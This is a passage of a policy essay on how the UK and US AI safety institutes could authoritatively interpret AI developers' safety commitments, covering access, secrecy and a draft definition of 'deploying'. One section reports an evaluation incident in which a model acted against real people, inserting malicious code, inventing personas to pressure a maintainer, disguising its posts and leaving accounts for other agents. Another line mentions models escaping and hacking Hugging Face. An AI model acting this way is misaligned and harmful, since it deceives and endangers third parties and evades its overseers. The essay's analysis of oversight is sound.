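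On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, a much blunter measure, on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and Bloomberg described the effect as a ban on releasing the models to any foreign national. An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreign users can become a ban on everyone. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

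About two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although its executives pointed out that the voluntary process in the president's order did not yet exist. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

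In October an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI waited for permission even though no law required it to. It had just seen a competitor lose its best products, so treating the request as optional would have been rash.

The order disclaims licensing, the export controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and no statute requires approval for a release. These are objections to calling the arrangement licensing, but they concern its legal form. The more important difference from ordinary licensing is that developers in June could not look up the requirements or appeal if an official misapplied them, whereas an applicant for a pilot's licence can look them up and can usually appeal. If this was licensing, its conditions were unpublished, so nobody else could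 learn from it what an acceptable release looks like.

In August the administration did write some conditions down, when it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But it kept the framework's contents private, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a select group of firms would know the details. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The review covers only closed models, so it excludes developers that let anyone download their models' weights (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026).

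None of this shows that a reading by CAISI caused any of the restrictions. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, not CAISI, approached OpenAI, and no published CAISI finding explains why the government held back one model and allowed the release of another. CAISI is in the department that used the export controls and works close to people who can stop a release, but its published readings have no known connection to their decisions.

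### Obedience without trust

Suppose that connection did exist. CAISI tells a developer that its model has exceeded the limit for dangerous hacking, and the developer holds the model back because it remembers what happened to Anthropic. That may well be the right result, but a rival company, a journalist or a British official learns only that the developer was afraid. Because nobody has told them what the limit was, they can't judge whether it was sensible or apply it to the next model.

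Secrecy also makes favouritism impossible to rule out. If two developers submitted equally capable models and the government cleared one in five days but held the other for thirty, the reason could be a flaw in the second model or the first company's political connections. A published standard would let outsiders compare the two decisions. Without it, people will judge them by what they already thought of the administration. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Some in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

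Legal compulsion can restrain a company that accepts an institute's reading of its commitments but fears losing customers to a competitor, which trust alone cannot do. An institute that could demand access to a model would also no longer need the developer's goodwill. But its dependence on government would become a more serious problem. Every reading would come from an office whose superiors could take a product off the market, and people would ask what those superiors wanted. Developers might also cooperate less. An engineer who expects a list of bugs in return will happily give testers a version of a model without safeguards, along with notes on its weak points. She will be more careful if the same test could lead to an export ban.

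The US government seems to be moving towards mandatory rules for developers anyway. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If CAISI receives those reports, it will know more than it does now. Whether others trust its interpretations of developers' commitments will depend largely on whether it can show them its reasons.

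### Which readings lose weight

The third premise, that suspicion deprives a reading of weight, is true of favourable readings but nearly backwards for unfavourable ones. Suppose an institute judges ten releases, four of which break the developer's promise, and passes three of those four because it fears losing access. It announces nine favourable verdicts, a third of which are wrong, and one unfavourable verdict, which is right. People who know about the bias should discount the favourable verdicts and take the unfavourable one very seriously. AISI had something to lose by publishing its findings on GPT-6 Astra, so its dependence on OpenAI makes them more believable.

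Political pressure is harder to correct for because it can bias a safety assessment in either direction. A government that wants its companies to succeed abroad has a reason to call their models safe, but it may also want to decide who can use those models, which gives it a reason to call them dangerous. Someone who heard in June that Mythos was too risky for foreigners, and in July that it no longer was, could not tell which motive was behind the statements.

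Suspicion that AISI is too friendly with OpenAI matters less because AISI publishes its counts and test conditions. Critics can look for the weakness in the test instead of speculating about motives.

But an institute gains only limited authority if people check its reasoning before they follow a reading, because they are relying on the reasons rather than the source. A reading from an institute they half trust could still reach the third step on the scale of weight used earlier, where it needs a reasoned answer, because a good argument deserves one whoever makes it. It reaches the fourth step, where it is treated as settled, only if people stop checking, and few will do that for an institute they suspect of yielding to a company or a minister.

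### AISI's accident in the summer of 2026

People also need to believe that an institute is good at its job. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that AISI had been comparing seven models on a cyber challenge. The models had open internet access, and the developers' classifiers were switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

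Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

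AISI acknowledged its own part in this. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for weaker models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no dedicated monitoring of the tests as they ran, so it caught the problem through general security checks.

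These admissions are awkward for a body that might be asked what counts as a "robust" control. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and AISI discovered it three days later, so AISI's own controls failed even the lenient reading of "robust" suggested earlier, which was detection by the next morning. A developer that AISI criticised for weak monitoring could fairly point to this delay.

However, an institute can also learn from such a mistake what its readings should require. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, told GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and suspended its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring, and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most testing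 around 1 October and described the changes as only the first phase. The GPT-6 Astra study used one safer method, in which the model attacked only simulated targets.

AISI's openness may also have influenced a developer. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. AISI's report was one such disclosure, but Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of its own, so AISI's report was at most part of the reason.

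AISI is an interested party in its own account of the accident. It looks better if the main cause was an unusually aggressive model than if it was a badly designed test, and Anthropic's interest is the opposite. AISI therefore said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. METR is a sensible choice, though it also tests Anthropic's models and so, like AISI, needs some goodwill from the company.

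AISI had also promised extra checks that its tasks were set up correctly. In the December result, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest network 12 times out of 12, but according to Thesis9, a setup error had given the model a head start.

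## What the institutes would need to become authoritative

Six things would make developers and their critics more likely to follow an institute's reading of a commitment: a mandate to interpret, a right of access to models, a published procedure, freedom to publish, protection from ministers and developers, and someone with a duty to answer. Governments would have to supply most of these. AISI can correct a faulty test itself, but it can't give itself a mandate that ministers have withheld or a right to models that companies share voluntarily. Some of the six would need legislation, but the mandate and the procedure probably would not.

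### The six conditions

A mandate for the institutes to interpret commitments could be one sentence long. The limits on AISI's role come from a policy paper that a government department published in 2023, so ministers could amend them without going to Parliament, and the Commerce Department could presumably do the same for CAISI. The sentence might let an institute state what a term in a public commitment requires, while still barring it from calling any model safe. The institutes would then lose their best reason for not answering when parliamentarians ask what "deploying" means. The main drawback is that if a developer followed AISI's published reading of "adequate" safeguards and criminals still used the model to shut down a hospital, people would blame AISI as well as the developer. Ministers would still have to say how much risk is tolerable.

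The case for giving institutes access by right goes back to at least 2024, when AISI could not get some developers' models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The Commons science committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused. Its chair, Greg Clark, said that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit their new models, WiredGov reported. AISI then secured access through persuasion for a while. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to the debate text in Westminster Brief. Four months later, AISI lost its early access at the White House's request.

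A legal right of access would end AISI's dependence on goodwill, but only as far as British law reaches. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer in a hurry might launch elsewhere first and in Britain a month later, so AISI would get access only after the model had been in use for weeks. The law would also have to specify which version AISI gets, because developers now switch off their filters for it voluntarily. CAISI's case is easier, since Congress could bind the American companies directly. Both institutes need access to a model to check whether a safeguard works, but not to define a term such as "deploying".

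A published procedure would set out who may comment on a draft reading, how the institute gives its reasons, when the reading takes effect and when the institute will revise it. Dates matter because a developer can fairly complain about a reading that appears a week after it releases a model. Anthropic already had its test results when it chose between two readings of "significantly help", and an institute that did the same would invite the same suspicion. Following the procedure would cause delay. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and reported on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so a three-month consultation could begin with one model and end with its successor. An institute could avoid the delay by issuing provisional readings that lapse after six months unless it confirms them.

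An institute's freedom to publish depends partly on who decides what is released. In a letter in late November, AISI told the Prime Minister that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The public could read the letter the next day because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it. A prime minister who disliked its contents might have kept it private.

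Developers can also withhold information. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But if a company can't redact details of a weakness in its filters, it may decide not to show anyone the filters. A workable rule would let an institute publish its interpretations of commitments and its dates of access at any time, and delay publication of technical details until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

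To be protected from ministers, an institute usually needs a director with a fixed term and a budget that nobody can cut in response to an unwelcome report. It also needs rules about moving between public bodies and companies, to protect it from developers. In her September letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah wrote that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford's case doesn't involve AISI, but AISI recruits from the same small circle. A one-year ban on joining a developer would deter some of the engineers AISI most needs, since it already pays less than the companies. Applying the ban only to the few people who write readings might be enough.

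Finally, developers should have to respond to an institute's readings of their commitments, which they can now ignore without anyone noticing. The American transport secretary must reply to the safety board's recommendations within 90 days, and a developer could have the same time to say whether it accepts a reading and, if not, what meaning it uses instead. A government could start without legislation by writing this duty into its own contracts for AI services. The institute would have to use the duty sparingly, because forty readings a year sent to six developers would produce 240 replies, and lawyers would write most of them to disclose as little as possible.

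| Condition | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to interpret commitments | No | No |
| Access by right | No; developers agree to it | No; it signs voluntary agreements |
| Published procedure | Partly; it publishes test methods and reasons, but has no set rules for consulting on readings | Partly; NIST takes public comments on draft guidance, but not on readings of commitments |
| Freedom to publish | Partly; it publishes awkward test results, but ministers answer questions about compliance | Little sign of it; the public learned of its GPT-5.5 results from OpenAI |
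| Protection from ministers and developers | No; it is part of central government and needs developers' cooperation | No; it is part of the Commerce Department and needs developers' cooperation |
| Somebody obliged to act or answer | No | No |

### The Commons report

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest British proposal that bears on these conditions. The committee, whose eleven members come from three parties, called AISI's work "invaluable" and attributed it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, both of which the members wanted to protect and strengthen. But they found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

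A right to see models would not require developers to answer an institute's findings. If AISI had tested GPT-5.5's final safeguards and found that they failed, while OpenAI's own staff found that they worked, OpenAI could still have released the model without anyone having to explain publicly why the company's assessment should prevail. A duty to answer would at least put the company's reasons on record. A power to stop a release, which the committee also found missing, would go further.

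The committee distinguished three other problems that people often treat as one. Acceptable risk is undefined, so nobody can show that a company's published threshold is too high. No independent body has to verify a company's safety claims. And a company does not have to produce evidence of safety before it releases a model. Solving one of these problems would leave the others in place. For example, an auditor could correctly verify that a model stays below a company's threshold even if that threshold were ten times too high.

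Under the committee's division of labour, ministers set the limit on acceptable risk and researchers advise them. This arrangement would suit AISI, and critics of the limit would know to complain to ministers.

The committee made recommendations on all ten of its gaps, including controls on training and internal deployment, stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and protection for whistleblowers. It also argued that five approaches may be necessary together:

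- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The duty to prevent harm could give an institute's interpretations the most authority, because courts would look for a more specific standard. AISI's guidance could provide one if Parliament let courts rely on it, as it did with the Highway Code.

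The ten gaps do not include the lack of an official interpreter for promises that developers have already made. The committee may have assumed that new law would make those promises unimportant. But legislation takes time, and Britain could not easily enforce it against a company that keeps its models and staff in California. The committee also wants both to strengthen voluntary cooperation and to create legal powers of access. These aims are in tension, because once a statute sets a minimum, some developers might provide nothing more. They can still coexist, as they do in tax, where most companies hand over their accounts without being forced to.

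### What ministers have offered

The nearest thing to a government reply came twelve days later, when Byrne questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at the Commons Liaison Committee. Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Byrne welcomed the principles as close to his committee's own, then asked whether the companies would accept them. Burnham replied that people in the leading labs had told him intervention was needed.

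*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a summary from the Prime Minister's Office, shows how far this was from the committee's report. The Prime Minister "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so a company could decline both. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and more money for testing and cyber defence, but no legal right of access to models and no power to stop a release. The government also plans to require essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and now data centres, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. This differs from requiring developers to report when a model escapes.

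AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. AISI will in effect have a mandate to interpret terms such as "independent" and "rapidly" if the standards define them, but not if they only restate the four principles at greater length. Nobody has yet called this a mandate.

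Burnham had promised such standards in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported him saying that they should secure the transparency and access governments need. The word "access" does not appear in the four principles of November, though experts could hardly check a developer's work without such access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported that he also described Britain as an honest broker between the powers and argued that elected governments should take the fundamental decisions. That role for governments fits the division of labour the business committee wants, but it leaves open what happens when they disagree.

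The government's older position, as Narayan stated it in a September 2025 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, was that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". A health regulator can check how a hospital uses a model, but it has no obvious way to check whether the developer kept a promise about biological weapons. Such a promise concerns the model itself and people who would never tell a regulator how they use it.

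### Verification by law in California

California has gone further than Britain in law. Under SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, and the report presents this approach as a way out of that dilemma because the law produces evidence in the meantime.

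The report also identifies the choice that most affects interpretation, which is how detailed a developer's framework has to be. If OpenAI's framework had stated clearly whether High cyber ability was enough to require misalignment safeguards, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been about facts. A state that accepts vague frameworks will have to interpret them itself whenever it verifies a claim. Developers may prefer vague frameworks because they are hard to violate.

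California will also need to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, according to the report. Britain, by contrast, has more than 100 technical staff but no law backing them. CAISI could help the states by publishing interpretations that their officials might use. Otherwise California, New York and Illinois could each define "robust" or "autonomy" differently, and a developer would have to satisfy the strictest definition or dispute all three.

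### Research bodies, auditors or a regulator

Some people would rather keep the institutes out of interpretation. The website on which de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter describes AISI as "a research organisation", and there is a good case for keeping it one. Researchers can admit doubt, as AISI did about whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. If a ruling against Anthropic had depended on that admission, lawyers on both sides would have wanted it changed. Developers might also stop confiding in people who could later judge them.

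This argument is stronger against rulings on named companies than against definitions published in advance. A testing body also can't avoid interpretation altogether, because it has to interpret a threshold to design a test for it. The institute could separate the two jobs internally, with one team that measures and another that writes interpretations without seeing unpublished results. The second team would lack some expertise, because the people who know most about what a jailbreak proves are the testers who make them every day.

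Supporters of self-regulation think that companies and private auditors can do the institutes' work. Londono sees the White House Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard. The number of auditors can grow as fast as companies will pay for them, which no institute can match. Auditors can also follow a company's controls all year instead of testing one model for a week. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection that the global market for AI assurance could reach $276 billion by 2030.

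One problem is that developers can choose their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because AISI and CAISI have also done testing, but they too test by invitation. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income would no longer depend on pleasing the company. Even honest and well-funded auditors could still disagree about what words mean. If four out of five auditors read "robust" strictly and the fifth reads it leniently, a developer has a reason to hire the fifth. A common interpretation from an institute would remove that reason.

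Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's AISI help set the requirements for assurance in sensitive areas such as critical national infrastructure, where the government may want domestic firms to do the checking. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses testing and certification bodies in many industries, could then certify the firms that meet those requirements. Government buyers would have a list of approved suppliers, and private customers would recognise the certificate. AISI's interpretations would gain practical force without AISI having to inspect every company.

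They accept that AISI could do this only after "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate", and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Another risk is that ministers would expect AISI to help the British AI assurance industry grow, which would give it a reason to set requirements that British firms can easily meet. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. It would be safer to give the job of promoting it to another body.

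Others think only a regulator would be enough. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. It also found that developers are too free to pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain. The committee's examples are mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, which AISI has set aside to focus on security.

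The argument for a regulator is strongest where keeping a promise would cost a developer billions. But a regulator would still need testers and an understanding of what the promise meant. It could get both from an institute, as the American aviation regulator gets findings from the safety board. A separate institute could also criticise the regulator. Relying on this plan alone would leave a gap, because the promises are already in use and need interpreting before any regulator exists.

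### A model statement on "deploying"

An institute's interpretation of a commitment need not be long. The hypothetical example here defines a term that the Seoul commitments leave undefined, and AISI could define it without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Term | "Before deploying that model or system", Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 |
| Reading | A developer deploys a model on the first day that (a) anyone other than its staff and contracted testers can use it, whatever the release is called, or (b) its staff or software agents use it for ordinary work. An assessment comes "before" that day if those who decide on deployment had the results at least five working days earlier. |
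| Reasons | The promise is useful only if somebody can act on the results. Calling a release "experimental" does not change who can misuse the model. A model in ordinary use inside a company can leak, be stolen or cause harm. |
| Examples | Deployed: a free "preview" on a public website; a model that 300 engineers use to write the company's code. Not deployed: a model that 40 contracted testers try for two weeks. |
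| Confidence | High for (a), moderate for (b). Five days is a convention, chosen so that everyone uses the same figure. |
| Limits | This statement does not cover the quality of an assessment, the level of acceptable risk, or any company's past conduct. |
| Dates | Draft 1 February 2027; comments by 15 March; in force 1 May, for later deployments only; review by 1 May 2028. |
| Replies | A developer that uses another meaning should publish it, with reasons, within 90 days. AISI will post the reply beside this statement. |

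Readers can use the "confidence" part to decide how to treat each claim. AISI would be explaining what the words already mean on public releases, and a developer that disagreed would need a very good argument. The five-day figure is only a convention, and if AISI didn't label it as one, a critic of the figure could cast doubt on the whole statement.

A developer could contest the draft on several grounds. The best textual objection is to (b). In the same commitments, companies promise "not to develop or deploy" a model in the extreme case, which suggests that developing and deploying are different stages. A company might therefore say that its engineers' use of a model is part of development. AISI could reply that a company can deploy a model while still developing it, and that the British government had already written of "internal deployment" seven months before the Seoul summit. That reply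 is reasonable but not conclusive, because the companies that signed the text came from several countries and had not agreed to British usage.

The developer could also object to the time required. If it puts 50 versions of a model into internal use each year and a proper assessment takes two weeks, a single team would need 100 weeks to assess one year's versions. AISI should probably accept this objection. It might require a full assessment only when a version is clearly more capable than the last one assessed, or when software agents get access to the open internet for the first time. The published statement would then include the objection, the figures behind it, and the change to the requirement.

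Evidence could also support a narrower reading. Suppose the developer argues that internal use is harmless because its staff are vetted and its network is closed. AISI could point to the OpenAI models that escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The developer might answer that its own network has withstood a year of attempts to break out, and offer to let AISI try. If AISI failed, a narrower rule for companies with similar controls would be reasonable.

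An American company might also question why a British institute should interpret its promise, since the Seoul text gives the main governmental role to a company's home government. AISI could reply that its statement is not binding, but a better answer would be to issue the statement jointly with CAISI, as the two did with their assessment of Kimi K3.

If the developer still disagreed, it could keep its own interpretation and publish it, so that critics would know which promise they were checking. Under the draft reading, Google would have deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the people who approved the release would have needed the test results by 18 March. Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it, so it might well have met that deadline. Parliamentarians could have settled the question by asking when the approvers received the results.
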